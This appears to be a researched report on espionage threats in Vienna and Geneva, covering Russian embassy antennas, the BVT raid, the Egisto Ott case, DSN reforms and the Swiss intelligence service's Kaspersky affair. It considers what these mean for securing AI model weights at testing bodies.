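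The DSN, which has presumably seen more than the photographers, is more definite. In its report on 2025, it calls the interception station in Vienna a central instrument of Russian intelligence in Austria and Europe, but it has not published its evidence. Murphy reports that when journalists asked the DSN's director, Sylvia Mayer, why these installations posed a particular threat, she said only that it had to do with their size and nature.

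In April 2026 the Austrian foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and asked Russia to lift the immunity of three embassy employees so that prosecutors could investigate them. Russia refused. Blackburn (2026) reports in *Austria expels three Russian Embassy staff over suspected antenna spying in Vienna* that the public broadcaster ORF revealed this on 3 May, after the three had left the country. The ministry confirmed the expulsions the next day. Even if Russia had lifted their immunity, prosecutors would still have had to show detriment to Austria.

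According to ORF, the installations allowed Russia to intercept data that international organisations in Vienna sent by satellite internet. Press accounts of ORF's report do not identify any organisation whose data was intercepted, and mention the IAEA, OPEC and the OSCE only as organisations based in Vienna. The ministry confirmed the report only in general terms. The expulsions and the suspicion behind them are official, but the public claim about the organisations' data comes from ORF.

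The Russian embassy called the decision to expel its staff "outrageous" and purely politically motivated, according to Fornusek in *Austria expels 3 Russian embassy staff members over suspected signals espionage*. The embassy said Vienna bore full responsibility for a further decline in relations and promised a strong response.

Austria could not take the dishes down itself, because its police may not enter the embassy without permission. The Vienna Convention requires the host's consent for a radio transmitter, but not for a dish that only receives signals. Austria would have to argue that the embassy was abusing its premises, and then persuade or pressure it to remove the equipment.

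### What a rooftop dish can collect

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator in time with the Earth's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky. It relays a signal from a ground station back down in a beam that may cover much of a continent, and any suitable dish in that beam receives the same signal as the intended recipient. An interceptor points a dish at the satellite, finds the right channel, records it, and uses software to separate the individual users' traffic. The satellite operator cannot detect the interception because the interceptor transmits nothing.

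Even without encryption, the method misses some traffic. Suppose an organisation in Vienna exchanges data with a field office in Africa by satellite. A dish in Vienna can pick up what the field office sends, because the satellite transmits it down to Europe. The satellite transmits the organisation's replies down to Africa, so the dish can pick them up only if one beam covers both regions. The dish can't intercept connections that run entirely through fibre-optic cable.

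Encryption takes away most of the rest:

| How the traffic travels | What the interceptor gets |
|---|---|
| By satellite, unencrypted | Everything: messages, files, and any passwords in them |
| By satellite, with encryption between a user and a website | Usually which sites the user visits, when, and how much data passes, but not the content |
| By satellite, inside an encrypted tunnel between two offices | The two ends of the tunnel, the times and the amount of data |
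| By fibre only | Nothing |

An interceptor can still learn from the timing and volume of encrypted traffic. If an inspection agency's link to a remote country suddenly becomes busy, an observer might guess that inspectors have arrived. An interceptor can also store the traffic in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the cipher later. Good systems make key theft harder by using a new key for each session and then deleting it. The interceptor's best remaining option is often to get the data before encryption or after decryption, which requires malware or an insider, such as the technician. This is one reason an intelligence service would want both dishes and recruiters in the same city.

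The dishes are probably the smaller worry for an AI testing body. An office in Vienna or Geneva has fibre, so it would have little reason to send model weights by satellite, where one terabyte would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Properly encrypted weights would also be useless to an interceptor. Unencrypted messages between testers about schedules, equipment or passwords would be more valuable, since they could help someone plan a theft by other means.

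Encrypting its satellite links would protect an organisation much more than leaving Vienna. Any dish inside the same beam can receive the same signal, whether it stands in Donaustadt or several hundred kilometres away. Vienna does give the interceptor a convenient site with diplomatic protection.

### Expulsions and visa refusals since May

On 23 October 2026 Austria expelled four more Russian diplomats. Three worked at the embassy, and the fourth belonged to Russia's delegation to the OSCE on military security and arms control, so membership of a mission to an international organisation did not prevent expulsion. The foreign ministry said the four had engaged in activities incompatible with their status, the usual diplomatic phrase for spying. An Austrian official anonymously confirmed the link to espionage in *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026),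 an Associated Press story published by ABC News, which put the number of Russian diplomats expelled since 2020 at 18.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Dmitry Lyubinsky, immediately said that a reaction was unavoidable. Two weeks later he promised measures proportionate but "inevitably painful" for Vienna, according to News.at's *Russland droht Wien mit Vergeltung wegen Ausweisungen* (2026).

When the government presented its espionage bill on 11 November, foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger said Austria had refused visas in 63 cases and expelled eight Russian diplomats since the three-party coalition took office in March 2025, News.at reported. The May and October cases account for seven of the eight expulsions. She said three installations had also disappeared from the "antenna forest" on the Russian embassy in the same period.

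Austria expelled 18 Russians in total, ten between 2020 and early 2025 and eight in the following 20 months, so the yearly rate roughly doubled. The policy has clearly changed, but the numbers are still small by European standards. Piekara (2026), in *Wiedeń jako rosyjski hub wywiadowczy w kontekście austriackiej neutralności*, sees a structural gap between Austrian counterintelligence policy and the practice of other EU and NATO states.

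The 63 visa refusals the minister cited may matter more than the expulsions. A refusal stops an officer before immunity begins, and it can prevent a sending state from replacing the people it has lost. However, she did not give the applicants' nationalities in the reported remarks, and a refusal shows only that the ministry had suspicions. Her claim about the antennas does not establish how many remain or whether the three that were removed were important.

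### Do many officers mean many thefts?

The presence of 73 or more Russian officers in Switzerland is weak evidence that they steal a great deal from the organisations in Geneva. Some of them watch exiles, spread propaganda or buy goods that sanctions forbid, all of which the FIS lists among the activities of foreign services. Others run operations elsewhere. According to Swissinfo, the Financial Times reported that Russia controls almost a third of its missions in Europe from Geneva and Vienna, so a large station in Geneva may partly threaten Berlin or Paris. Many of the officers who target the organisations will spend years meeting people who know nothing useful or who report the contact.

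The head count can also understate the danger because it leaves out visiting officers, proxies and hackers working from abroad. One well-placed source could be more useful than fifty officers on the diplomatic circuit, especially if that source could copy a model's weights in an afternoon. A testing body could better judge its risk by how many people could copy the weights and how likely a colleague would be to notice. The number of officers in town mostly indicates how many recruitment attempts to expect.

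Not all the attempts come from Russia and China. According to the NDB's 2026 report, some states use their services to spy on economic competitors and even on military allies. Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance documents in 2013, has said that the CIA posted him to Geneva under diplomatic cover. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the US government had intercepted phone calls of the IAEA's director general in Vienna. Western services are less prominent in the Austrian and Swiss reports, presumably in part because they are also partners that supply warnings. A Chinese developer asked to lend its model weights to a testing body in either city would have good reason to ask how the host country was guarding against American intelligence officers.

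## How Austria's domestic intelligence service was compromised

The BVT, the interior ministry's domestic intelligence agency from 2002 to 2021, lost control of its secrets in two ways. In February 2018 Austrian police raided its offices and took files, acting on accusations that never led to a conviction. One of its officers, Egisto Ott, also sold information to Russia for years, according to a jury verdict of May 2026 that he is appealing. In July 2026 prosecutors alleged that Ott and a former superior wrote the anonymous dossier that prompted the raid.

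### An anonymous dossier

The dossier reached Austrian journalists in 2017. *Causa BVT* (Lindorfer, 2026) describes 26 pages containing the names and duties of interior ministry staff and an accusation that seemed scandalous at the time. The dossier alleged that a head of unit had obtained blank North Korean passports and given three to South Korea's intelligence service. The story was plausible because Austria's state printing works had produced passports for North Korea and a friendly service might well want a few blanks. If no superior had approved the transfer, it could have been an abuse of office.

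Several investigative reporters spent months on the dossier and gave up. One of them, Thalhammer (2026), recalls in *Exklusiv* that it contained a little truth but was basically nonsense. She thinks it persuaded the authorities because its makers understood intelligence work and released it shortly before a parliamentary election. Her account is openly hostile to the politicians involved, but the outcome of the criminal cases supports her view of the dossier.

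After the October 2017 election, the ÖVP and the Freedom Party (FPÖ) formed a coalition government. Herbert Kickl of the FPÖ became interior minister, which put him in charge of the BVT.

An anonymous accusation should lead to a search only if someone independent confirms it. The prosecutors believed they had such confirmation from four main witnesses. According to Thalhammer, the most important was Martin Weiss, once a powerful department head at the BVT, and Kickl's people had pushed the other three to testify. A member of the minister's staff accompanied some of the witnesses to their interviews, which should have made the prosecutors question how freely those witnesses were speaking.

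### The raid of 28 February 2018

On 28 February 2018, police searched the BVT's offices in Vienna and the homes of several officials. The state prosecutors for economic crime and corruption (WKStA) led the operation, which a judge on standby duty had approved at short notice. The officers came from the EGS, a police unit that normally deals with street crime such as drug dealing. Its commander was also a local councillor for the FPÖ.

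Using outsiders made some sense, since a unit that worked closely with the BVT might have warned its colleagues there. But street-crime officers have no particular experience with classified files, and a commander from the new minister's party was bound to raise suspicions about the motive.

The searchers took phones, computers, storage media and paper files. According to press reports at the time, some of the material came from the office of the head of the BVT's extremism section, who was a witness, not a suspect. Her section watched right-wing extremists, some of whom had contacts in the FPÖ. Critics suspected the real aim was to learn what the BVT knew about them, but no court has found that.

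Kickl's part is disputed. According to a prosecutor's note that came out in the later parliamentary inquiry, the ministry's top official said Kickl had told him to clean up the BVT. Kickl denied having steered the investigation and said the judiciary had ordered the searches. He was formally right about the searches, because prosecutors had applied for the warrants and a judge had granted them.

The judge's approval was the main safeguard, but in August 2018 the Vienna Higher Regional Court ruled that the search of the BVT's offices had been unlawful and upheld only one of the home searches. Austrian authorities must assist one another, so the prosecutors could have asked the ministry for the files before sending in the police.

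The prosecutors had a reason not to request the material, since a request would have warned the suspects, who could have deleted anything incriminating. A narrower search would also have prevented this, because the police could have sealed the relevant drives on the spot and let a judge decide what the prosecutors could read. Instead, the ruling came six months after the searchers had carried the material out of the building, and the prosecutors could still use it as evidence.

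The ministry suspended the BVT's director, Peter Gridling, in March 2018, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the suspension in May and he went back to work. Lindorfer reports that all proceedings against officials accused in the dossier ended in dropped charges or acquittal. For some officials this took years, and Thalhammer notes that a number of innocent officials had to stand trial before they were cleared.

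In spring 2018 parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which questioned ministers, prosecutors and BVT staff until the following summer. By then the coalition had collapsed over an unrelated scandal, and Kickl had lost his post. The inquiry made a great deal public, including the prosecutor's note, but the parties drew different conclusions from it. A parliamentary inquiry is also too slow to stop a search that takes a single day, though it can embarrass a minister a year later.

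There is no public evidence that any of the seized material reached a foreign service. The raid did damage mainly by showing other countries that files containing their secrets could be taken from the BVT without its consent. It also distracted the BVT for years. While its leaders were defending themselves in court, fewer people had time to look for a real spy among the staff.

Austrian police could not lawfully raid a UN body in this way, but they could seize whatever that body had given to the domestic service. If a testing organisation in Vienna told the service which employee it suspected of copying model weights, the organisation would not control the file recording that suspicion.

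### Egisto Ott and the police databases

Ott was a chief inspector at the BVT and had earlier served as a police liaison officer in Italy and Turkey. The jury found that his customer was Jan Marsalek, an Austrian who had been chief operating officer of the German payments company Wirecard. Marsalek fled in 2020 when the company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He is probably in Russia, and investigators believe he works for its intelligence services.

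Ott made unauthorised searches in police and other databases to help Marsalek find people whom Moscow was hunting, according to *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds* (Murphy, 2026). They included Dmitry Senin, a former Russian intelligence officer who has since claimed asylum in Montenegro, and Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian journalist who had led the reporting on the poisoning of the Russian double agent Sergei Skripal in Britain. Prosecutors said that Ott supplied Grozev's address in Vienna and that Marsalek then arranged a break-in at the flat. Grozev moved out of Austria when he learned he was a target.

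Police databases normally record who searched for what, but the log only helps if somebody reads it and asks the officer which case required the search. Ott admitted that he had saved results in his private Gmail account or in BVT case files unrelated to the people concerned. A supervisor who compared a sample of his searches with his assignments would have had a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

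Ott's supervisor may not have wanted to notice what he was doing. The Insider's *Jury finds former Austrian intelligence officer Egisto Ott guilty of espionage* identifies Weiss as Ott's direct superior in 2017 and as another associate of Marsalek. Weiss later worked for Marsalek and is suspected of helping him escape from Austria. If that suspicion is right, a check run only by Ott's chain of command was worthless. Someone outside the department needed to review the logs.

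According to the indictment, as summarised in Brussels Signal's *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia* (2026), Ott also sent requests for assistance to partner services in Italy and the United Kingdom and used European databases without authorisation. The officials who received such a request would have seen a colleague from a friendly agency asking about a name. Requiring a second Austrian official to see the case behind every request abroad and sign the request would have made such requests much harder to send.

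The information Ott allegedly passed on included addresses, car registration numbers and travel movements. None of this is a state secret in the usual sense, and thousands of police officers can look some of it up, but it is dangerous in the hands of people who intend to burgle, recruit or kill someone. The Insider, whose staff were among the targets, says Marsalek's messages suggest a plan to kidnap or murder Grozev and the outlet's editor-in-chief, Roman Dobrokhotov. A foreign service interested in an AI testing body could use similar searches to learn where a technician lives and when they travel. This is an inference from Ott's methods, and there is no report that he looked up anyone at an international organisation in Vienna.

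### Phones from the Danube and an encrypted laptop

In 2017 several senior officials in the interior minister's private office went on a boating trip and fell into the water with their work phones. Murphy reports that the court found Ott had provided Marsalek's network with three of these phones. Bell writes in *Austrian ex-intelligence officer found guilty of Russia spying charges* that Ott copied the contents and passed them to Marsalek and Moscow.

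The phones would have held years of messages between people close to the minister. Someone must be responsible for a damaged official phone until a technician has repaired or destroyed it, and a signature at each handover would have shown where these three went. Strong encryption might have made these precautions unnecessary, as long as nobody gave the repairer the passcodes.

The laptop was a SINA-S, a model with hardware that EU governments use for secure communications. The court found that Ott provided it to an accomplice of Marsalek for €20,000. Prosecutors said it ended up with Russian intelligence.

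The buyer of one such laptop can take the hardware apart and look for weaknesses, which is probably why it sold for more than a stolen computer normally would. The laptop alone doesn't let the buyer read every government's messages, because each user's traffic depends on secret keys, and an administrator who knows that a device is missing can block its keys. A regular inventory that required each officer to produce the device would have revealed the loss, if not prevented it.

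In August 2019 a Russian operative shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Chechen exile, in a Berlin park. According to Brussels Signal, Ott then wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong, with suggestions for future killings, and the jury convicted him of this as well. Database checks could not have stopped him, because an experienced police officer could write much of such an analysis from general knowledge. The remaining safeguard was to take the warnings about Ott seriously, and by then he had been under suspicion for two years.

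### Early warnings and slow arrests

Foreign intelligence services raised concerns about Ott as early as 2017. The Insider says these services are believed to include the CIA and Britain's MI6. Ott had repeatedly forwarded data from his official email address to a private account, which an ordinary mail filter could have blocked or at least reported.

The ministry suspended Ott, but he later got a post at its police academy, and his network of contacts remained active. According to Bell's account of the charges, he collected data until 2020. After leaving the BVT, he presumably depended on people who still had access. Suspension removes only the suspended person's own access, and his colleagues will still take his calls unless someone tells them why he left. The court also convicted another former intelligence officer as Ott's accomplice and sentenced him to probation, according to GNA's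 *Austrian ex-intelligence official Ott convicted of spying for Russia* (2026).

Police first detained Ott in early 2021, then released him. Weiss, whom they had also questioned, left for Dubai, where the Austrian courts can't reach him. Police arrested Ott again three years later. By then, British police had obtained messages between Marsalek and a group of Bulgarians who were spying for Russia in Britain, several of whom a London court convicted in 2025. The messages did not name Ott, but GNA reports that they described operations investigators said he had evidently carried out.

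Austrian police arrested him on 29 March 2024, and a Vienna court released him in late June. ABC News' *Austrian court frees a former intelligence officer* reports that the court saw no present danger that he would offend and no indications that he had committed offences after his detention in 2021. Prosecutors later disagreed, alleging in their indictment that he had acted on Marsalek's orders until 2022. The release was lawful and did not prevent the trial. But if the prosecutors are right, a foreign warning, a suspension and a first spell in custody did not end the spying.

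Much of the evidence that restarted the case came from abroad. Even an honest, well-run service depends partly on foreign tips, since a spy's employer is in another country, but the Austrian authorities had access to the emails, the search logs and the suspect from 2017.

### The verdict

The trial began in January 2026 and included about 12 days of hearings and around 40 witnesses. On 20 May, after deliberating for more than eight hours, the jury found Ott guilty of supporting a Russian intelligence service to Austria's detriment. It also convicted him of misuse of office, bribery, breach of trust and aggravated fraud. The court sentenced him to four years and one month in prison. The Insider, citing *Profil*, also reports convictions for disclosing state secrets and violating the Foreign Trade Act.

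The jury acquitted Ott of some lesser charges, which Brussels Signal does not name. It evidently accepted the core of the prosecution's case, because the espionage charge alone carried a maximum of five years. His lawyer, Anna Mair, said she was surprised that a man with no previous convictions had received nearly the maximum sentence.

Ott denies having worked for Moscow. He says a superior ordered him to search for Senin after being approached by an allied Western service that hoped to recruit Senin. He did not name the service. The story isn't absurd, since Western agencies do try to recruit Russian defectors and sometimes ask partners for help. But it would not obviously explain the sale of the laptop, and the jury rejected it. If the BVT had required a written order for every covert operation, filed where neither the officer nor his superior could change it, a court could have tested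 the claim quickly.

Prosecutors told the court that Ott was "not romantic about Russia" and had acted for money and out of frustration with work, according to Bell. They said he was paid more than €80,000 between 2015 and 2022, or over €10,000 a year. Because sums that small can go unnoticed in a household budget, an employer looking for similar officers might learn more from a passed-over promotion or an unresolved grievance than from a bank statement.

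As of mid-July 2026, the verdict was not final. Ott had filed a plea of nullity, which challenges the trial for legal errors, and an appeal against the sentence. The prosecutors had also appealed, seeking a longer sentence.

Russia also had a spy in Austria's armed forces. In June 2020 a Salzburg court convicted the retired colonel, whose spying prompted the 2021 motion on the espionage law, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Because he worked outside the BVT, his case suggests that weak internal controls were not limited to that agency.

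### Did Ott and Weiss write the dossier?

On 13 July 2026, Vienna prosecutors announced a further charge over the 2017 dossier. They allege that Ott mailed the 26 pages to a journalist that summer and that Weiss had given him information for it. Both men are presumed innocent (News.at, *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott*, 2026). Ott has always denied writing the dossier, and his lawyer declined to comment on the new charge.

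The offence is breach of a duty of secrecy, which carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The prosecutors say that the disclosure violated the privacy of the people named and endangered public order and national security. As reported, they do not allege in the charge that Russia ordered the dossier or that the two men planned the raid. *Profil*, which has seen the investigators' file, reports that it deals with the part Russian interests may have played. The file is unpublished, and no court has yet tested *Profil*'s account.

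The prosecutors of 2018 had a dossier and a leading witness, Weiss, who appeared to confirm it. If the charge is true and Weiss helped to write the dossier, they made an elementary mistake by treating his testimony as independent confirmation. The investigators should first have asked where the dossier came from. This would have been difficult to establish because the document was anonymous, but they could have asked who had access to the facts in it, and those people would have included Weiss, a former head of department at the BVT.

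If Ott and Weiss wrote the dossier, as the charge alleges, two insiders brought down their own agency by giving the rest of the state a reason to attack it. The raid, which until now could be seen as a domestic power struggle that happened to weaken the BVT, would then be connected to Ott's spying. The two men would not have needed to control the minister or the prosecutors, only to write something that a new minister would be glad to believe.

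Even if the prosecutors' account is correct, there are other possible explanations for the dossier. Both men could have had grudges against colleagues. Foreign services were also raising concerns about Ott around the summer of 2017, so he may have wanted to discredit the people who might investigate him. A wish to help Russia would fit his conviction, but the facts can be explained without it.

A separate charge, from 22 May, alleges that in December 2018 Ott gave a former FPÖ member of parliament confidential information about an occasional BVT informant. The information concerned ATIB, the Austrian branch of Turkey's religious authority. If he did this, he could still learn an informant's identity, directly or through someone else, a year after the first warnings. News.at expected the court to hear both charges together, probably in the autumn. Weiss is very unlikely to appear.

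### From the BVT to the DSN

The digital rights group epicenter.works wrote in *Verfassungsschutz 2021* (2021) that the BVT urgently needed reform to restore the trust of the public and of other countries, and that all parties agreed on this. The group still wanted changes to the government's bill. Parliament passed the law in July 2021, and the DSN replaced the BVT on 1 December.

The BVT's officers collected intelligence, which means learning about a threat early and often keeping quiet about it. They also investigated crimes, which means gathering evidence that will come out in court. The DSN has separate branches for the two tasks, under one director. In principle, an officer investigating a suspect no longer needs to see everything the intelligence branch has collected, so a single insider should have less information to sell.

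The law also tightened vetting. Applicants must pass a trustworthiness check before they start, and the service repeats it at intervals. BVT staff who wanted to transfer to the new service also had to pass it. An independent commission now supervises the service alongside the existing parliamentary subcommittee and reports to parliament. This addresses one of the weaknesses in the Ott case, because an employee who distrusts a superior can turn to somebody outside the hierarchy.

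Parliament also responded to the raid by adding a provision to the code of criminal procedure. An authority can now object when searchers want to seize certain classified intelligence material. The material then stays sealed until a court decides whether prosecutors may use it. This directly addresses the failure of 2018, because a judge now sees the secrets before the investigators do.

The law left the service inside the interior ministry, so a minister can still influence its budget, senior appointments and priorities. A future minister who disliked the DSN could not easily repeat the raid, but could use these powers to weaken the service less visibly. This risk was relevant in early 2025, when the FPÖ, by then led by Kickl, had won an election and was negotiating to form a government. The talks failed, partly over who would get the interior ministry.

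### Could it happen again?

There is little public evidence on whether the DSN would stop another officer like Ott, and what there is is mixed.

The best evidence that the reform works is a case the DSN caught. In a debate in the Bundesrat (2025), the upper house of parliament, an FPÖ member brought up a DSN employee who had come under suspicion. State secretary Jörg Leichtfried replied that the DSN had discovered what was planned before anything happened because its security mechanisms worked well. He added that nine terrorist attacks had been prevented in Austria in the previous two years and that successful international cooperation was possible again.

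If his account is right, the DSN did in one case what the BVT failed to do for years. But he was defending his own department in a political debate, and he didn't give enough detail for an outsider to tell how serious the case was or how the service discovered it. The case also means that an employee who had presumably passed the new vetting was apparently planning something improper. Vetting reveals debts, lies and odd contacts at the time of the check, but people change afterwards, so the service also needs to monitor how its staff use their access.

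The clearest evidence of a remaining weakness is that the DSN told Austria's court of audit, the Rechnungshof (2026), that it had no means of vetting companies. The DSN had planned a high-security network with an external firm, but dropped the firm after information came up about a German payments company, presumably Wirecard, and about possible related links to Russia.

That task belonged to the Abwehramt, the military counterintelligence agency, which had certified the firm as safe in February 2021. The check relied on information people had provided about themselves and did not cover specific questions of espionage prevention. The Abwehramt had no legal basis for using intelligence in the check, and the civilian and military sides could not share what they knew about a company.

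The DSN deserves some credit for pulling out, and the certificate predates the agency. But a firm that builds a secure network may learn its layout and weak points, and could do more harm than most employees. The reform introduced close vetting of staff but relied on suppliers' own descriptions of themselves, which left an obvious gap.

Ott's searches also show a limit of the reform. He used police databases, and most officers with access to them do not work for the DSN. The 2021 law could not make all of those officers pass its vetting. How the police audit their own logs determines whether an officer in another department could look up a journalist's address today. Regular figures on how many searches the police check, and how many they find unjustified, would be better evidence than ministers' assurances.

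Another leak as large as Ott's is probably less likely than in 2017, because the DSN vets its staff more thoroughly, compartmentalizes more of its work and has outside supervisors. A smaller leak remains quite possible. An AI testing body in Vienna would be unwise to hire a local network contractor simply because the firm held an official clearance of the kind the auditors described. The testing body would need to check for itself who owned the firm and who would install the equipment.

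## The Swiss intelligence service and Kaspersky

From 2015 to 2020, the cyber team of Switzerland's FIS worked closely with Kaspersky, a Russian company best known for antivirus software. A partner intelligence service warned that information from the team had reached Russian military intelligence. Kaspersky and the team's former leader reject the accusations, and no court has ruled on them. Official inquiries have established that the team collected data unlawfully and that its superiors hardly supervised it, but they have not established what the team gave Kaspersky.

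### Why the team needed Kaspersky

The FIS set up the team hurriedly in 2014. The government wanted the team to spot new kinds of cyberattack early and work out who was behind them, according to *Vorkommnisse im Ressort Cyber des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes (NDB)* (Oberholzer, 2022), the public summary of an inquiry for the defence ministry. The attackers were mostly foreign states.

State hackers usually reach a victim through servers they have rented or broken into, often in several countries. An investigator who copies one of these servers may find the malicious program, traces of other victims and sometimes the address the hackers connected from. A small country's intelligence service sees only a few such servers. An antivirus company has software on computers all over the world, so it may already have found the same program on many of them.

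The team's leader, whom the broadcaster SRF calls W., described Kaspersky as "essential" because the FIS lacked the expertise and resources to detect hacking on its own. The quotation comes from a secret report on the FIS's 2021 internal investigation. SRF obtained information from the report and published its findings in June 2025. The English version is Swissinfo's *The Russia affair in the Swiss secret service*.

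Swiss law gave the team another reason to look for shortcuts. Telecommunications secrecy covers records of who connected to whom over the internet, and the FIS may collect them only with approval from a court and the defence minister, which takes days or weeks. The team instead asked internet providers for the records, and the providers handed them over voluntarily. Team members believed that the FIS could accept anything people chose to give it.

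Oberholzer, a former federal judge, found this practice unlawful but concluded that nobody had broken the law on purpose. Even the independent authority that supervises the FIS had known how the team got its data, and in August 2021 it still called the practice a legal grey area.

### A service within the service

According to the secret report, the team ran its own computer systems, built its own hacking devices and used private mobile phones for work. W. wrote to Kaspersky from a private email address, and the team also shared intelligence over Threema, an encrypted messaging app, partly in private chats. The report lists nine Kaspersky employees as contacts, one as a "person of trust". FIS rules require staff to document such contacts, but the team did not. The team also secretly paid another supplier through Kaspersky, so Kaspersky presumably learned who that supplier was.

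Private phones and missing records make it very hard to check later what someone sent. Oberholzer had access to all the relevant FIS files and questioned 13 employees, but he could not reconstruct most individual operations because the team had not recorded them systematically.

The FIS had put the team in a data management department that played no part in collecting or analysing intelligence. Its head largely let W. do as he liked. Top managers knew roughly how the team worked and did not ask for details. The results probably discouraged questions, since the team detected attacks on Switzerland and gave partner services information that they valued highly. Oberholzer found it hard to blame any one person.

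W.'s motives are less clear than Ott's. When the team risked losing an important supplier, W. wrote in an internal chat that "we will be like everybody else". SRF interprets this as a sign that W. feared losing status, which seems plausible but is a lot to infer from one message.

### What the team gave in return

The team had a contract with Kaspersky for data on cyberattacks. It reportedly also gave the company material informally, including malware samples. The secret report says more generally that the FIS passed server images and recordings of network traffic to private companies, hoping to get valuable information from them on other occasions. In one chat, W. asked a colleague to collect data unrelated to a serious attack as "just a present" for a company that SRF does not name.

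Security firms routinely exchange malware samples, because a firm that has a sample can update its software to block the program. Christo Grozev, the journalist whose address Ott allegedly supplied to Marsalek, told SRF that samples could still help Russia's hackers see why an attack had failed and adjust their methods. For that to happen, Kaspersky would have to pass the samples on or a Russian service would have to take them, and there is no public proof of either.

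A server image is more sensitive because it is a full copy of the disk, including files stolen from victims. Handing over an image of a server used by Russian hackers would also reveal that Switzerland had found the server.

If hackers broke into the computers of an AI testing body in Geneva, the body would probably ask the FIS for help, and the investigators would want images of the affected machines. If a machine held model weights, its image would contain them too. The body could keep the weights on a separate encrypted disk and leave that disk out of the image. It should also get a written commitment on whether any private company will see the material.

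### The claim about Russian military intelligence

According to the secret report, it is unclear which data the team exchanged with companies such as Kaspersky. The report describes one leak as "extremely critical". A partner service reported that an FIS employee had passed information through Kaspersky to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Part of it was classified and concerned Russian agents who had been in The Hague in March 2018. The partner warned that the information could also reach the FSB and endanger lives.

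This claim reached the public at third hand, from a foreign partner service through the FIS's report to SRF. The partner may well have had a good source inside Russia, but it would have been reluctant to reveal it, so the FIS could not easily check the claim. If several services had the same information, the partner may also have been right about the leak but wrong about its route.

Even if the information did travel through Kaspersky, the employee may not have meant it to reach the GRU. Sending a file to a trusted contact at a security company to get help with a case is reckless, but it is not necessarily spying for Russia. Grozev told SRF that this was espionage on behalf of Russia, which goes further than the published evidence. SRF also points out that Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the same month and that a Swiss laboratory analysed the poison, but the secret report, as SRF describes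 it, does not establish a connection.

### Two years of warnings

The chronology in the secret report dates the first warning about a leak to Kaspersky to September 2018. Blick's *Affaire Kaspersky* (2026), an agency story, dates the partners' warnings from 2021. The earlier date is more convincing because the FIS had already acted against W. in December 2020.

Over the next two years, two Western services repeatedly complained about an illegal transfer of data and warned the FIS about W. The director knew of the suspicions by spring 2020 at the latest. On 3 November 2020, during a Covid lockdown, top FIS officials met one of the two services in Geneva. Both services threatened to stop cooperating if W. stayed. In December the FIS made him work from home, and he then left the agency.

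It is unclear who at the FIS received the early warnings, so the delay is hard to judge. An unproven accusation against the head of a very successful team is awkward to act on. But without accusing anyone, the FIS could have required every message to Kaspersky to go through an official account from 2018 on.

W. took a laptop with him that held both official and private data. He returned it in March 2021 to be set up again, and his former team overwrote it several times, which makes old files practically impossible to recover. The secret report could not determine whether anyone had ordered this. Wiping a returned computer is normal, particularly one with private files, so there may be an innocent explanation. Still, the FIS should have copied the disk first, since it had known for at least a year that W. was under suspicion. It did not open its internal investigation until April.

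As part of that investigation, the FIS seized phones and laptops from members of the team and handed them to the federal police. It secured a large set of data but decided not to analyse it, mainly for employment law reasons.

### What the supervisors found

The supervisory authority did analyse that data. AB-ND's *Datenbeschaffung durch Cyber NDB* (2025) summarises the audit, which began in June 2022 because the earlier inquiries had not clarified the team's contacts with private companies. The auditors found a few hints that the team might have passed information on, but could not establish whether it had.

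The auditors also corrected both earlier inquiries' finding that the team's data was almost purely technical. The data included IP addresses, which identify devices on a network. The auditors counted these as personal data because the FIS can ask who is using a Swiss IP address. Whoever received the addresses might also have been able to identify people, though a foreign company could not have made the same official request.

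The audit's strongest criticism is of the FIS's corrective measures. The FIS announced immediate measures in May 2022 but did not carry out all of them. It had promised to shut down the system that stored the cyber team's network data, but kept it running because the team could barely work without it. It also wrote new procedures without adding new controls. When the audit work ended in February 2024, there was still no requirement for anyone outside the team to review what it did. The auditors doubted that the team's managers would have noticed abuses in time.

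The FIS told SRF that it had expanded its checks in the reorganisation that began in 2021, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the audit. The FIS reorganised the team again in March 2024. By January 2025 it could plausibly show AB-ND that the team's management had improved, and AB-ND made no recommendation on that point.

A dual check would have worked only with a ban on private phones and email, because a second officer can't stop a file from going to Moscow unless it passes through a system the officer can see.

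### The denials

Kaspersky told SRF that it has no inappropriate ties to any authority. It said that Russia's surveillance law, known as SORM, does not apply to it and that it does not have to give information to the Russian government. Grozev believes that Russian law makes a connection with the intelligence services inevitable for such a company.

Kaspersky may be right about SORM, which mainly covers telecoms operators, but a company with its headquarters and many of its staff in Moscow is open to pressure regardless of what the law requires. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Lithuania have barred some of their authorities from using its software, but Interpol still works with the company. Kaspersky has moved part of its infrastructure to Switzerland and opened a centre near Zurich to demonstrate its transparency.

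W. responded through a lawyer, who said that W. had cooperated fully with the investigation in 2021, that the FIS had made no accusation against him as a result, and that SRF's questions rested on baseless assumptions. The lawyer added that W. could easily refute them but had to keep official secrets even after leaving. W. does have this duty, so the public has heard much more of the case against him than of his answer to it.

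Oberholzer's finding that nobody acted intentionally only partly helps W., because it concerns the data from internet providers and does not settle what happened with Kaspersky.

### The inquiry of September 2026

After SRF's report, defence minister Martin Pfister commissioned another inquiry, from the law firm Lenz & Staehelin. He invited FIS staff to write to a confidential mailbox that only the investigators could read. Several did, and the investigators interviewed them. The ministry announced the results and published a summary on 21 September 2026. Hediger, in *Nun alles gut beim Ressort Cyber vom NDB*, sets out the findings:

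| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Are there still doubts about whether the team's collection of data from internet providers was legal? | No, earlier inquiries had clarified this sufficiently |
| Did former team members delete data on a large scale? | No indications of it |
| Did the team systematically pass network data to Kaspersky? | The inquiry could not rule it out |
| Is there other evidence of illegal political espionage? | Nothing solid beyond the suspicions already reported to prosecutors |
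| Has the FIS carried out earlier recommendations? | Yes, in principle, including those of the supervisory authority |

The inquiry largely cleared the old team, and Pfister said he was very happy with the result. The finding on deletions contradicts one of the most damaging claims in the secret report, though it does not rule out that a single laptop was wiped. Dominique Müller, the lawyer who led the inquiry, told journalists that some uncertainty remained about the cooperation with Kaspersky. An administrative inquiry is meant to find faults in an organisation and cannot convict or acquit anyone.

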